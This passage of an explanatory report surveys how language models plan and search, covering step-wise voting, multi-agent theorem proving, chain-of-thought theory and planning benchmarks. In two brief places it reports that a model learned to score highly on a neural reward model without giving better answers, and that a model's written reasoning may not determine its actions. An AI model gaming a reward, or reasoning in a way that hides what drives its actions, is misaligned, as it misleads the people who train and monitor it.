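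Each call gave the model the rules, a strategy for solving the puzzle, the current position of the discs and the previous move. The model returned the next move and the resulting position, and the program passed both to the next call. The strategy needs no other history, so leaving it out loses nothing and keeps a long record of earlier moves from distracting the model.

Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without reasoning training. It erred on roughly one step in a thousand, so its chance of getting a million steps right was practically zero. The program therefore sampled each step several times and stopped when one answer led every other by k votes. Unlike majority voting on whole answers, which usually fixes the number of votes beforehand, this rule takes more votes only when the answers disagree.

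The chance that such a vote goes wrong has a simple formula. Suppose that each vote is right with probability p, independently of the others, and that every wrong vote is for the same wrong answer. This is the worst case, because wrong votes spread over several answers are less likely to win. Any sequence of votes that the right answer wins contains some number w of wrong votes and w + k right ones. Its probability is

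pʷ⁺ᵏ · (1 − p)ʷ

Swapping every right vote for a wrong one, and every wrong vote for a right one, gives a sequence that the wrong answer wins by k. Its probability is

pʷ · (1 − p)ʷ⁺ᵏ

The winning sequence is (p / (1 − p))ᵏ times as likely as its mirror image, whatever w is. Every winning sequence has exactly one mirror image, so the right answer's total chance of winning exceeds the wrong answer's by the same factor. One of them eventually wins, which means that the two chances add up to 1. Therefore

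P(step error) = 1 / (1 + (p / (1 − p))ᵏ)

A task of s steps succeeds with probability (1 − P(step error))ˢ. If p = 0.99, then p / (1 − p) = 99, and a million steps turn out as follows:

| Required lead k | Chance of a wrong step | Chance of a million right steps | Average votes per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | practically zero | 1 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | practically zero | 2.04 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 36% | 3.06 |
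| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% | 4.08 |

Raising k by one makes errors about 99 times rarer but takes only about one more vote per step. The lead required for a given reliability therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, and the total number of calls grows only a little faster than the number of steps. Even a model that is right at 90% of steps would have a 98% chance of completing a million steps, using k = 8 and about ten votes per step.

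Voting works this well only because the steps are small. If each call had to produce a thousand moves, a model with p = 0.99 would almost never get them all right, so collecting several matching right answers would take an enormous number of calls. Meyerson and colleagues show that the expected cost rises exponentially with the number of steps in each call.

With k = 3, the calculated chance of success at GPT-4.1 mini's error rate was at least 95%. The program also discarded any answer longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, because earlier tests suggested both were signs of faulty reasoning. In the full run, the error rate rose to about 10% for answers longer than roughly 700 tokens. The program made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. Most steps needed only three valid votes, but one took 18 rounds.

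### What the vote assumes

The formula uses the same p for every step and treats the votes as independent. As with votes on whole answers, more votes don't help against a mistake the model tends to repeat. Suppose that at one step the model gives the same wrong answer 70% of the time. With k = 3, the right answer wins at that step only 7% of the time, so the whole task succeeds at most 7% of the time.

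Meyerson and colleagues found some errors of this kind. If errors were independent, they would have expected the first two votes to both be wrong on at most one or two steps. Both were wrong much more often when the researchers kept long and badly formatted answers, and discarding those answers removed some of the excess. They suggest rewording the prompt between votes so that one unlucky phrasing doesn't affect every vote.

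A wrong step that wins its vote is also hard to repair, because the next call starts from the resulting position, which does not show that an earlier move was wrong. *LEAD* (2026), which tests one step per call on the Towers of Hanoi and a puzzle called Checkers Jumping, refers in its full title to a "no-recovery bottleneck".

The method also depends on a known way to divide the task. People chose the steps and put the strategy in the prompt, and a few lines of code could have produced every move. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge this and say their result tests execution, not the insight needed to find a strategy. For a task such as writing a proof, nobody knows the steps in advance, and two good versions of a step rarely match word for word.

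Meyerson and colleagues also tried a more general program on the multiplication of long numbers. Some calls proposed ways to split the task in two, others voted on the proposals, and the program kept splitting until the pieces were small enough to solve. The preliminary results were promising. They leave open whether there are important problems that cannot be divided this way, or whose division would take too much computation to find.

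### What splitting costs

A call can miss something important because the information that makes it important is in another call's prompt. Suppose one chunk of the passcode document contains "the code is the year Maria was born", and a chunk fifty pages later contains "Maria was born in 1974". The call that processes the later chunk is instructed to find sentences about a code, and nothing in its prompt shows that the sentence about Maria is relevant. The final call then can't find the answer, even though every call followed its instructions correctly. Overlapping chunks don't help when the sentences are so far apart. A second round of calls could help if the program searched the document again for whatever the first round had shown to be relevant.

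The division itself can be wrong. *Thinking Like a Mathematician* (2026) describes how systems that prove theorems can get stuck on the route they chose at the start. When a system can't prove a step, it adds a condition, then extends the argument to justify that condition, and so on, which produces a long chain of conditional arguments that is hard to follow. The paper's workflow uses an agent that looks for counterexamples to the key steps, to catch a bad route early. Other agents work on the problem in parallel, and each reports at the end of the round where its route is blocked, so a coordinator can decide what to try next.

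A good division, in contrast, can save money. *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (2026) tested a system that proves short programs correct, with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the model. The complete system solved 30 problems for $110.94. Without the component that plans lemmas (intermediate results used in a proof), it solved 27 for $157.06. The difference of three problems could be luck, but removing the component raised the cost on all three benchmarks.

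Errors can also arise when a program combines the results. *Viva La Vida* (2026) describes a proof search in which one model wrongly claimed to have solved a problem, and the program sent its proof to three others for review. Gemini and GPT rejected it. The request to Claude failed with a technical error, which the program also recorded as a rejection, so the verdict looked unanimous although only two models had judged the proof. The proof was faulty, so the verdict was still correct. But if all three requests had failed, the program would have recorded three rejections of a proof that no model had reviewed. It could have avoided this error by storing "no verdict" as a separate result.

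Wrongly accepted results may do more damage, because other calls build on them. *Turing Agent* (2026) describes two systems, Danus and Ansatz, whose agents share a store of established facts. A language model reviews each claim before it enters the store, and this review is less reliable than a formal proof check. One false lemma could mislead every agent that uses it, including agents whose own reasoning is sound.

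### Teams of agents

An agent is a model that a program calls in a loop. The model chooses an action, such as running code or searching the literature, sees the result and chooses again. By 2026, several groups had built teams of agents that divide up a research problem. In Aletheia, a mathematics agent that Google DeepMind introduced in February 2026, one part proposes steps, another looks for flaws and a third repairs them (InfoQ, 2026). DeepMind's AI co-mathematician, introduced that May, has a coordinator and parallel workstreams, keeps a record of failed hypotheses, and asks a person for help when it gets stuck (Scripps AI Enablement, *AI co-mathematician*).

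Larger proofs need more careful assembly. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) presents a Google Research system that tracks how the parts of a proof depend on each other. Agents develop independent parts at the same time, and the system then joins them into one proof. It keeps unresolved objections with the result so that later rounds can address them. In August, Google (2026) reported that teams of agents, which can run for hours or days on Gemini 3.7 Flash, had solved seven open problems in mathematics and computer science. One was Knuth's Cycles Conjecture. Its proofs ran to more than 40 pages, and the proof checker Lean verified them.

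### The number theory papers of December 2026

On 2 December 2026, Google DeepMind posted two papers on number theory, 261 pages in all. They concern number systems in which factorisation may not be unique. An ordinary whole number has only one factorisation into primes. If the square root of −5 is added to the whole numbers, 6 can be written both as 2 × 3 and as (1 + √−5) × (1 − √−5), and none of these factors can be broken down further. Mathematicians use a finite structure called the class group to measure how far a system is from having unique factorisation.

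The main paper proves a 1984 prediction by Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra about the elements x of a class group for which 5x = 0. They predicted that there are exactly two such elements on average in imaginary quadratic fields, the number systems built on the square root of a negative number. Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn had proved the corresponding result for 3x = 0 in 1971, but nobody had shown even that the average for 5 was finite.

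Cogentic, a system of agents running on an unreleased version of Gemini 4, found the proof. According to 新智元's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026), a coordinating agent splits the problem into several lines of attack, which independent provers pursue in parallel. One group of reviewers then checks each draft for errors, while another compares drafts from the same round to look for shared blind spots. All the reviewers are told to treat every step as wrong and every citation as false until they have confirmed it.

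This design addresses several of the problems described above. When the reviewers reject a draft, the system keeps any lemma that still holds, rechecks it and adds it to a permanent ledger, which also lists dead ends so that later provers can avoid them. The coordinator is not allowed to guess at the answer or favour an approach, which should make it less likely to keep patching a bad one. The reviewers who compare drafts look for correlated errors, which a vote among the provers would miss.

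Cogentic first proved that the average grows no faster than a power of a logarithm, which greatly improved a bound that had stood since 2000. It then proved that the average is bounded. After the researchers urged it to find the exact value, it showed that the average is greater than 1 and finally that it is exactly 2. A key idea was to introduce a second element, y, and replace the condition 5x = 0 with two simpler ones, 2x = y and 2y = −x, which together give 4x = −x, or 5x = 0.

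Carlo Pagano, a number theorist at DeepMind and Concordia University who had written a doctoral thesis under Lenstra, guided Cogentic. *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports that Cogentic made the discovery under Pagano's guidance, and *DeepMind Says Gemini 4 Agents Proved a 42-Year-Old Maths Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Pagano steered the system. 新智元, citing the main paper's section on the collaboration, gives Pagano a smaller part in the first proof and reports that Cogentic had completed it before Pagano understood enough of it to identify the central idea. The accounts are compatible if the guidance was mostly choosing the problem and setting the next goal.

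Pagano then generalized the idea from 5 to any odd prime and gave the method back to the agents. Cogentic used it to find a new proof of the 1971 theorem and to prove the main result of the second paper, a bound on how widely the number of elements with 3x = 0 varies. This bound implies that 3 divides the size of the class group in a positive proportion of quadratic fields, both real and imaginary. Aletheia2, the successor to Aletheia, used the same approach to improve the known bound for 7, and also helped Pagano develop the general method and polish the papers. According to DeepMind, Cogentic translated the main theorems of both papers into Lean, which verified them. Radar Digital reports that DeepMind did not post the Lean code with the papers but promised to add it soon.

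Cogentic doesn't always need a mathematician to guide it. A week earlier, Google had posted six of its papers, including one with a theoretically faster method for factoring whole numbers. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google's Cogentic AI Posts Six Math Proofs in a Day* that people contributed only the initial prompt. In the December work, Pagano's clearest mathematical contribution was to extract a reusable method from a finished proof. It is harder to judge how much dividing the work among agents helped, since the same model might have found the first proof in one long run.

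## Searching within one long chain of thought

A model can make many attempts in one long chain of thought. It can't erase a losing move, but it can write that the move fails and try another. In the Game of 24 with 4, 9, 10 and 13, the chain of thought might read: "4 + 9 = 13 leaves 10, 13 and 13. Then 13 + 13 = 26 leaves 10 and 26, which make 36 or 16. And 13 − 13 = 0 leaves 0 and 10. No good. Go back to 4, 9, 10 and 13 and try 13 − 9 = 4." To backtrack, the model only has to copy an earlier state from the text.

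### What written steps make possible

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, each of which processes all the tokens in parallel. If it answers at once, its layers limit how many dependent operations it can do in sequence, however long the problem is. Theorists therefore compare it to a circuit of logic gates, whose depth is the longest chain of gates from input to output. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a transformer that answers at once can solve only problems in the class TC⁰. These are the problems that constant-depth circuits can solve with a polynomial number of gates, meaning that the number grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length, such as n³.

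Some familiar tasks appear to lie outside this class, including evaluating arithmetic expressions with brackets and solving systems of linear equations. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) proved in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* that a transformer of fixed depth can't answer all such problems directly unless its size grows faster than any polynomial. The proof relies on a widely held but unproved assumption about circuits.

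With written steps, five layers of constant width are enough for the arithmetic. The model does one operation per line:

- 7 × (2 + 3) − 4
- 7 × 5 − 4
- 35 − 4
- 31

Each line depends on the one before, so the chain of dependent operations grows with the text. Feng and colleagues describe this as an increase in the transformer's effective depth.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved a more general result. They compared transformers with Turing machines, a standard mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one cell at a time. For an input of length n and a chain of thought of t steps,

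TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ TIME(t² + n²)

TIME(t) is the set of problems a Turing machine can solve in about t steps, and CoT(t) is the set a transformer can solve with t written steps. The right-hand side ignores logarithmic factors. The first part means that t written steps are enough for a transformer to do anything a Turing machine can do in t steps. Together, the two parts imply that transformers with polynomially many written steps can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time.

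One such problem is deciding whether a route leads from one point in a network to another. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a transformer can do this by writing out a depth-first search in about n² steps. A chain whose length grows only with the logarithm of n adds little, and a transformer using one probably still can't solve this problem in general.

Their proof also addresses the complaint that models cannot erase. A transformer can only add to its text, so it cannot overwrite symbols as a Turing machine does on its tape. In the construction, each token records one step of the machine, including the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. To read the current cell, the network adds up the recorded moves to locate the machine, finds the last time it was there, and reads the symbol it wrote then. Suppose the machine wrote 1 in a cell at step 10 and 0 in the same cell at step 40. When the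 machine next returns to that cell, the network reads the 0, although the record of the 1 is still in the text. A model that always uses the latest record for a cell therefore loses no computing power by being unable to erase.

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves a similar result for circuits, showing that a transformer can simulate any circuit of T gates by writing T steps. In one of its experiments, transformers had to combine a series of rearrangements of five objects. Without written steps, their accuracy was mostly about 20%, the same as guessing.

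### A single neuron

The network that generates the steps can be as simple as one artificial neuron. *The Surprising Expressivity of a Single Neuron with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (Magen, Joshi and Vardi, 2026) replaces the whole transformer with one. The neuron multiplies each earlier token, a 0 or a 1, by a fixed weight, adds the results, and outputs 1 if the total is at least zero and 0 otherwise. The new token is added to the text, and the process repeats.

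They proved that such a neuron can simulate any circuit of s gates of this kind in about s² steps, however deep the circuit is. The neuron uses the same weights at every step, and each weight depends only on how far back a token lies, so two pairs of connected gates the same distance apart in the text would have to share a weight. The construction avoids this by spacing the gates so that every pair is a different distance apart. For example, the six distances between positions 0, 1, 4 and 6 are the numbers 1 to 6.

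It follows that one neuron can carry out any polynomial-time computation, given suitable weights and suitably formatted input. Almost any network has this expressive power if someone is free to choose its weights, so it is weak evidence that a particular language model can plan.

### What the theorems leave out

Some planning problems can't be solved in polynomial time. NP-hard problems probably can't be, including the logic puzzle in Pachet and Roy's proof. A chain of thought that tried every assignment of 50 true-or-false variables in that puzzle would have to go through about 10¹⁵ assignments. Merrill and Sabharwal note that even a polynomial number of steps is probably impractical with a large transformer.

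The theorems also guarantee only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. Magen and colleagues prove that a neuron of their kind can be learned efficiently from examples that include every written step. Learning from final answers alone is hard in the worst case if some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, as cryptography assumes. To illustrate the positive result, they trained one neuron on complete records of an image classifier's internal activity, and the neuron then agreed with the classifier on about 99% of test images.

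Feng and colleagues found the same contrast when they trained transformers on four tasks, including arithmetic and linear equations. Models trained to answer directly mostly scored below 60%. Models trained on written solutions learned the tasks and also handled longer inputs than those in their training data.

Even a model that has learned the right procedure may not carry it out reliably. The tape construction works only if the network finds the latest record every time, and Cheng and colleagues' experiments with wrong drafts suggest that trained models don't always ignore what they should. In *Planning with Transformers*, Futuhi and Sturtevant (2026) consider this unreliability one reason that theoretically powerful models still fail at planning. They cite Searchformer, a transformer that learned to write out the steps of A* search. Its performance fell as the tasks became more complex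 and the text grew longer.

They also prove that, in an idealised model, the chance of an error at each step rises as irrelevant text accumulates, until the network does no better than picking tokens at random. If the network sees only the relevant text, the error rate stays constant. The theorem describes a long-run limit, and GPT-5's 2,176 additions in one turn show that a trained model can take many steps before anything like this happens.

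In Futuhi and Sturtevant's own system, a program stores blocks of text and shows them to a small transformer one at a time. The transformer writes new blocks and names the one to read next. It solved over 99% of problems in Blocksworld and in a puzzle about sorting pancakes, and another version ran a depth-first search through mazes. But they trained it on procedures that people already knew. In Blocksworld, for instance, it put every block on the table and then built the goal, which requires no search. The result shows that small transformers can carry out a long procedure reliably if each step's input contains only the text they need.

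### Training on searches that include mistakes

Most worked solutions in a training set show only the successful path, so a model trained on them sees few examples of how to recover from a bad step. *Stream of Search (SoS)* (Gandhi, Lee and colleagues, 2024) trained a model on written records of whole searches, including the dead ends.

They used Countdown, the version of the Game of 24 with varying targets. *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) gives a small example in their format, with the numbers 2, 3 and 5 and a target of 10:

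1. 2 × 5 = 10 leaves 3 and 10. These give 13 and 7, so the search goes back to the start.
2. 2 × 3 = 6 leaves 5 and 6. These give 11 and 1, so the search goes back again.
3. 2 + 3 = 5 leaves 5 and 5, and 5 + 5 = 10.

The training text contains all three attempts, including the moves back to the start. A conventional training example would contain only the third.

Gandhi and colleagues generated 500,000 such records for games with four numbers, using 12 variants of breadth-first and depth-first search. Only 57% of the records reached a solution. They trained a transformer with 250 million parameters on these records, and an identical one on a correct solution to each of the 500,000 games. The model trained on searches solved 51.27% of new games and the other solved 25.73%, even though the first had far fewer correct solutions in its training data.

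Part of this advantage comes from having more attempts. The model trained on solutions made one attempt, while the searching model could make many within the 4,096-token limit. Countdown also makes failure easy to recognise, because the model only has to compare two numbers. Still, the searching model learned to backtrack using ordinary next-token training and left-to-right generation, which is evidence against one of the critics' claims.

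The model could also improve on the search programs it learned from. Gandhi and colleagues had it attempt games from the training set, then trained it on its successful searches, repeating this three times. This raised its accuracy on new games by about 5 percentage points, and a form of reinforcement learning that rewarded short, correct searches raised it by about 6. The improved models solved about 36% of a set of games on which the original search had failed, and about 4% of a set that none of the 12 search programs could solve. They also made fewer arithmetic errors and visited fewer states.

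The method needs a search program to generate the first examples, and such a program is hard to write for most tasks. The records also grow quickly. With five numbers instead of four, a single search can take 60,000 tokens.

### Search learned from rewards

Reinforcement learning doesn't need written examples of searches, because it rewards the model for trying a second approach whenever that leads to a right answer. R1-Zero received no examples of backtracking during this training, though the ordinary text used to train its base model may have included some.

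*DeepSeek-R1* measured the change by counting ten words, including "wait", "mistake", "retry" and "check". Their frequency rose five- to sevenfold during training. "Wait" hardly appeared at first, turned up occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000. DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length at about step 8,200, which may have contributed to the later increase.

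Counting words is a crude way to detect search, because the list also includes "but" and "however", which are common in any argument, and because a model can write "wait" and then repeat the same step. The rise in accuracy on the hardest of five levels in a set of mathematics problems, from about 55% to 90%, is better evidence. It shows that the training worked, but not how much of the gain came from backtracking.

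The finished model, R1, also adjusted the length of its reasoning to the problem. It used fewer than 100 tokens for sums like 1 + 1 and many more for hard problems, where it often checked its steps or started over. A search program with fixed settings would use about the same amount of computation for both.

### DeepSeek's failed tree search

DeepSeek had also tried Monte Carlo tree search early in R1's development. The model divided its answers into steps, and a second network, called a value model, estimated how promising each partial answer was. DeepSeek planned to train both networks on the answers the search found, then search again with the improved networks. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that this didn't work at scale, for two reasons.

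The first reason is that a chess player has a few dozen legal moves, while a language model can continue a text in vastly more ways. DeepSeek limited how many branches each state could have, but this could leave the search stuck among mediocre answers. The second reason is that the value model guides every step, and it is hard to train one that judges partial answers accurately. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which includes R1 as a case study, explains that without a good value model the main model could not keep improving through search.

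The same difficulty appeared in Chen, White and colleagues' experiments, where tree search needed a very accurate evaluator. DeepSeek avoided it by eventually training R1 with simple rules that checked only final answers. It had found that, during large-scale training, a model could learn to get high scores from a neural reward model without giving better answers.

Tree search can help train reasoning models, even though it failed for DeepSeek. *DeepSearch* (2025) describes a method that uses Monte Carlo tree search during reinforcement learning to find solutions that ordinary sampling misses. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 62.95% on mathematics tests, the best result for its size at the time. Its training took 5.7 times fewer GPU hours than extended training without the search. R1-Zero was several hundred times larger, so the result doesn't show that the method would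 have worked for DeepSeek.

### Does the written search decide the move?

A model could write out a search and then choose its answer on other grounds. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* using four-in-a-row, a board game in which two players take turns placing a piece in any empty cell of a grid with four rows and nine columns. The first to get four in a line wins. The game is less common online than chess, so models are less likely to play it from memory.

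Twenty-seven models played a tournament of 1,404 games, with four games between each pair. A few models entered twice, at different reasoning settings. Outsiders could read the complete reasoning of only 14 of the 27, which gave 9,696 chains of thought to analyse. GPT-5 turned each chain into a tree of the moves the model had considered. A person also transcribed 140 of the chains, and GPT-5's trees matched the person's in maximum depth 98.6% of the time and in their entirety 75% of the time.

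Depth counts moves by either player, so a depth of two means the model's own move and one reply. The average maximum depth was 1.78, ranging from 1.00 to 3.48 across models. Earlier research estimated a depth of between four and six for people playing the same game, with better players looking further ahead. That research had to infer depth from people's choices instead of from written thoughts, so the two figures are only roughly comparable.

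Models that built larger trees tended to win more. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, built larger trees and won more games at its high reasoning setting than at its medium one. Breadth, the number of first moves a model considered, predicted its win rate. Depth made no detectable difference after controlling for breadth. But the comparison included only 14 models, and those that searched more broadly also tended to search deeper, so depth could still have a modest effect.

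Chen and colleagues then asked which rule best predicted each model's choice from its tree. All the rules used the same formula to score a position, based on the centre of the board and on unfinished lines of two or three pieces. Suppose a model considers two moves with these scores:

| | Score right after the move | Score after the opponent's best reply |
|---|---|---|
| Move A | 5 | 1 |
| Move B | 3 | 2 |

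A player who uses the whole tree picks B, because the opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the player. A myopic player, who looks only at the position right after the move, picks A.

The myopic rule predicted choices better than the full-tree rule for all 13 models with enough data. When only one of the two rules was right, it was the myopic rule 1,236 times and the full-tree rule 512 times. A third rule could give deeper positions any weight from zero to one, and the best weight was close to zero for every model. Earlier research had found that the full-tree rule predicted human players' choices better.

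Myopic play in this sense can still respond to threats without looking ahead, because the scoring formula counts the opponent's unfinished lines. The models that gave such threats more weight won more games. The result also depends somewhat on the formula. With a more general one, the weight on deeper positions was still zero for ten models, but between 0.21 and 0.44 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and the two settings of GPT-OSS-120B.

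In another experiment, the researchers deleted parts of three models' reasoning and had each model choose its move again from what remained. They always deleted the final statement of the decision.

| Also deleted | How often the move changed, by model |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 0.0% to 2.1% |
| The largest branch about a rejected move | 1.2%, 0.0%, 0.4% |
| The whole branch about the chosen move | 32.0%, 38.8%, 60.2% |
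| That branch, except paragraphs about the model's own first move | 4.1%, 2.5%, 4.5% |
| That branch, except those paragraphs and ones about the opponent's reply | 3.7%, 2.1%, 2.4% |

The reasoning about the chosen move clearly mattered, but the lookahead added almost nothing to the plain discussion of that move. This argument has a gap, because the models wrote the remaining paragraphs while the lookahead was still in the text. If a sentence such as "this move is strong" sums up a long analysis, deleting the analysis afterwards would change little, even if the model had relied on it. The comparison of rules doesn't have this weakness, and it supports the same conclusion.

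Chen and colleagues suggest that ignoring distant positions may be sensible if the model often predicts them wrongly. They also warn people who monitor chains of thought that the search a model writes out may not determine its action.

The study covers one game, and none of the models is newer than 2025. The models with readable reasoning did not include GPT-5, Claude or Gemini. Unlike many puzzles, a two-player game also requires the player to carry scores back from later positions, taking the worst case at each of the opponent's turns. In the Game of 24, the model only has to find one successful line and copy it out. Models that use lookahead poorly in four-in-a-row could therefore still search successfully in mathematics.

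### Keeping the branches apart

In a single chain of thought, failed attempts can influence later ones. Tree of Thoughts keeps attempts separate but needs many model calls. *TSLM* (Kim, Doo and Seo, 2026) combines the two approaches by training a model to write a tree.

At each state, the model lists several next steps in one piece of text and marks each as promising, a dead end or a solution. A simple program then copies each promising step into a separate branch of text, which the model continues. Each branch contains the steps that led to it and the alternatives listed before it at each point, but not the results of exploring those alternatives. In the Game of 24, the text would already contain 13 − 9 = 4 when the model proposed 10 − 4 = 6, so the model would be less likely to repeat itself. The text would not contain the failed attempts that followed from another first move.

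Kim and colleagues trained versions of the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 on fewer than 10,000 examples per task. They trained one on correct solutions only and another on whole searches written as continuous text, as in Stream of Search. For Tree of Thoughts, they counted a problem as solved if any of the first 100 completed branches was right, while every other method had one attempt.

| Task | Solutions only | Search in one text | Separate branches | Tree of Thoughts, any of 100 |
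|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 17.0% | 47.0% | 100% | 32.0% |
| Routes on a 10×10 grid | 78.2% | 99.7% | 100% | 95.0% |
| Routes on a 20×20 grid | 33.0% | 81.1% | 91.5% | 42.7% |
| GSM8K | 55.8% | 55.9% | 61.6% | 62.3% |

Comparing the second and third columns is the most informative, because both models learned from failed attempts as well as successful ones. Separating the branches raised the score on the Game of 24 from 47% to 100%, and also helped on the larger grids, which were bigger than any in the training data. A model trained by reinforcement learning solved only 15% of the games and 24% of the small grids, fewer than the model that had only copied solutions, so it is a poor stand-in for reasoning models like R1.

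The gains were largest where a program could generate a complete search tree for training. For GSM8K, the researchers had to build trees from a model's own samples and add the known solution. The method scored 61.6% there, barely more than the 60.8% from reinforcement learning.

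## How language models score on planning tests

Users usually care more about whether a model's plan works than about how the model searches for it. Automated planning, a branch of AI much older than language models, has standard tests of whether a plan works. Both sides of the dispute over whether language models can plan have relied on these tests.

### A planning task and its disguise

A planning task consists of a starting state, a goal and a set of actions with conditions and effects. Researchers usually write tasks in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), with one file for the general rules of a domain, such as deliveries by truck, and another for the particular task. In simplified form, one action might look like this:

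```
drive(truck, a, b)
    before: truck is at a, and a road connects a to b
    after:  truck is at b, and no longer at a
```

If a truck and a parcel are in Leeds and the goal is to have the parcel in York, a valid plan is to load the parcel, drive to York and unload it. VAL, the validator used in LLM-Modulo, can confirm that the plan is valid. Any valid plan is enough in satisficing planning, while optimal planning requires a shortest one.

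A language model might solve this task without using the rules, because it has read so much about trucks and parcels. To prevent this, researchers often replace the names with random strings. The same action might become:

```
xq7(k, m, n)
    before: zor(k, m) and pel(m, n)
    after:  zor(k, n), and no longer zor(k, m)
```

Disguising the names in a planning problem doesn't affect a classical planner, a search program that treats all names as arbitrary labels, but it greatly lowers the scores of many language models. According to *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026), even moderately sized models solve 60% to 70% of standard Blocksworld problems, because phrases such as "pick up" mean much the same in these problems as in ordinary text. When the names are disguised, models without reasoning training score close to zero.

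A high score on tasks disguised with random strings suggests that the model can work from the rules alone. A low score is harder to interpret, because random strings are also harder to read and tell apart.

### From GPT-3 to o1

Much of the case that language models can't plan came from Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University, which introduced the benchmark *PlanBench* (2022). Since then, the group has tested new models on one part of it, a set of 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks and plans of 2 to 16 steps. In an early study by the group, *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), GPT-3 and the open model BLOOM failed every problem with five blocks. The group concluded that GPT-3 seemed to rely mainly on pattern matching.

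As of September 2024, the best model without reasoning training, Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, solved 62.6% of the 600 ordinary Blocksworld problems. But none of the ten models compared in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) reached 5% on Mystery Blocksworld, a version with disguised names. The researchers also gave GPT-4 a key for translating the disguised names back into the ordinary ones. It still solved only 10%, compared with about 35% of the ordinary problems, so unfamiliar words alone don't explain the failure.

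o1-preview, an early version of OpenAI's o1, did far better, solving 97.8% of the ordinary problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones. Valmeekam and colleagues also made a new disguise from random strings, in case the published one was in o1's training data, and o1-preview solved 37.3% of the problems that used it. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) reports similar results in the delivery domain Logistics, where o1-preview solved 94% of problems with ordinary names and 52% with disguised ones.

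The improvement faded on longer problems. OpenAI's o1-preview solved 23.6% of 110 ordinary Blocksworld problems that had 6 to 20 blocks and required at least 20 steps. Most of the problems it solved needed fewer than 28 steps. Valmeekam and colleagues described older language models as approximate retrievers and o1 as an approximate reasoner. That distinction limited their claim that language models can't plan mainly to models without reasoning training.

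### Against the competition winners

The PlanBench problems are small and could have been in a model's training data. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) uses 360 newly generated tasks, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. The largest Blocksworld tasks had 477 blocks, and some plans needed more than 1,000 steps. A 2026 update added newer Gemini models.

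Each model received the PDDL files, two solved examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had no tools, so it couldn't write and run a search program. VAL checked the plans, and any valid plan counted. For comparison, the researchers ran LAMA, a widely used classical planner, and two winners from the 2023 competition, DecStar and Scorpion Maidu. Each planner had up to 30 minutes per task.

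| Model or planner | Tasks solved, ordinary names | Tasks solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA | 204 | 204 |
| DecStar | 227 | 227 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more tasks than any of the planners, and with random names it came within three of the best one. Its lead of 11 tasks with ordinary names is small, and it varies greatly by domain:

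| Domain (45 tasks each) | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, random names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 29 | 34 | 31 |
| Childsnack (making and serving sandwiches) | 23 | 44 | 40 |
| Floortile (painting a floor in a pattern) | 21 | 25 | 18 |
| Miconic (taking passengers up and down in a lift) | 45 | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers (collecting data on another planet) | 31 | 16 | 15 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes to target squares) | 22 | 15 | 14 |
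| Spanner (collecting spanners to tighten nuts) | 30 | 45 | 44 |
| Transport (delivering parcels by truck) | 33 | 30 | 34 |

Most of the advantage comes from Childsnack and Spanner. Corrêa and colleagues note that language models do especially well in domains with repetitive patterns of action. In Spanner, a worker walks down a corridor to a gate with loose nuts and cannot turn back, and each spanner works only once. Picking up every spanner along the way solves any task, but a general planner such as LAMA has to search for a solution, and LAMA solved only 15 of the 45 tasks.

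Gemini 3.1 Pro trailed most in Rovers, Miconic and Sokoban. Sokoban has no comparable rule, and a box pushed into a corner can't be moved again, so a solver has to look ahead. The planners also have different strengths, and using the best of the three in each domain would solve 253 tasks, eight more than Gemini 3.1 Pro solved.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's chains of thought show that it consistently recognised Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport from their structure, even with the names disguised. For instance, it noticed that the rules described pushing things around a grid. It may then have used methods it had learned for the familiar version. But recognition can't explain most of its success with random names, because it never identified the other four domains, and its total there fell only from 141 to 134. Its total in the four it recognised fell by the same amount, from 104 to 97.

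### How close to the shortest plan

A valid plan may still include unnecessary moves. In Blocksworld, Gemini 3.1 Pro often put every block on the table and then built the goal from scratch. This always works, but it can move blocks that were already in the right place.

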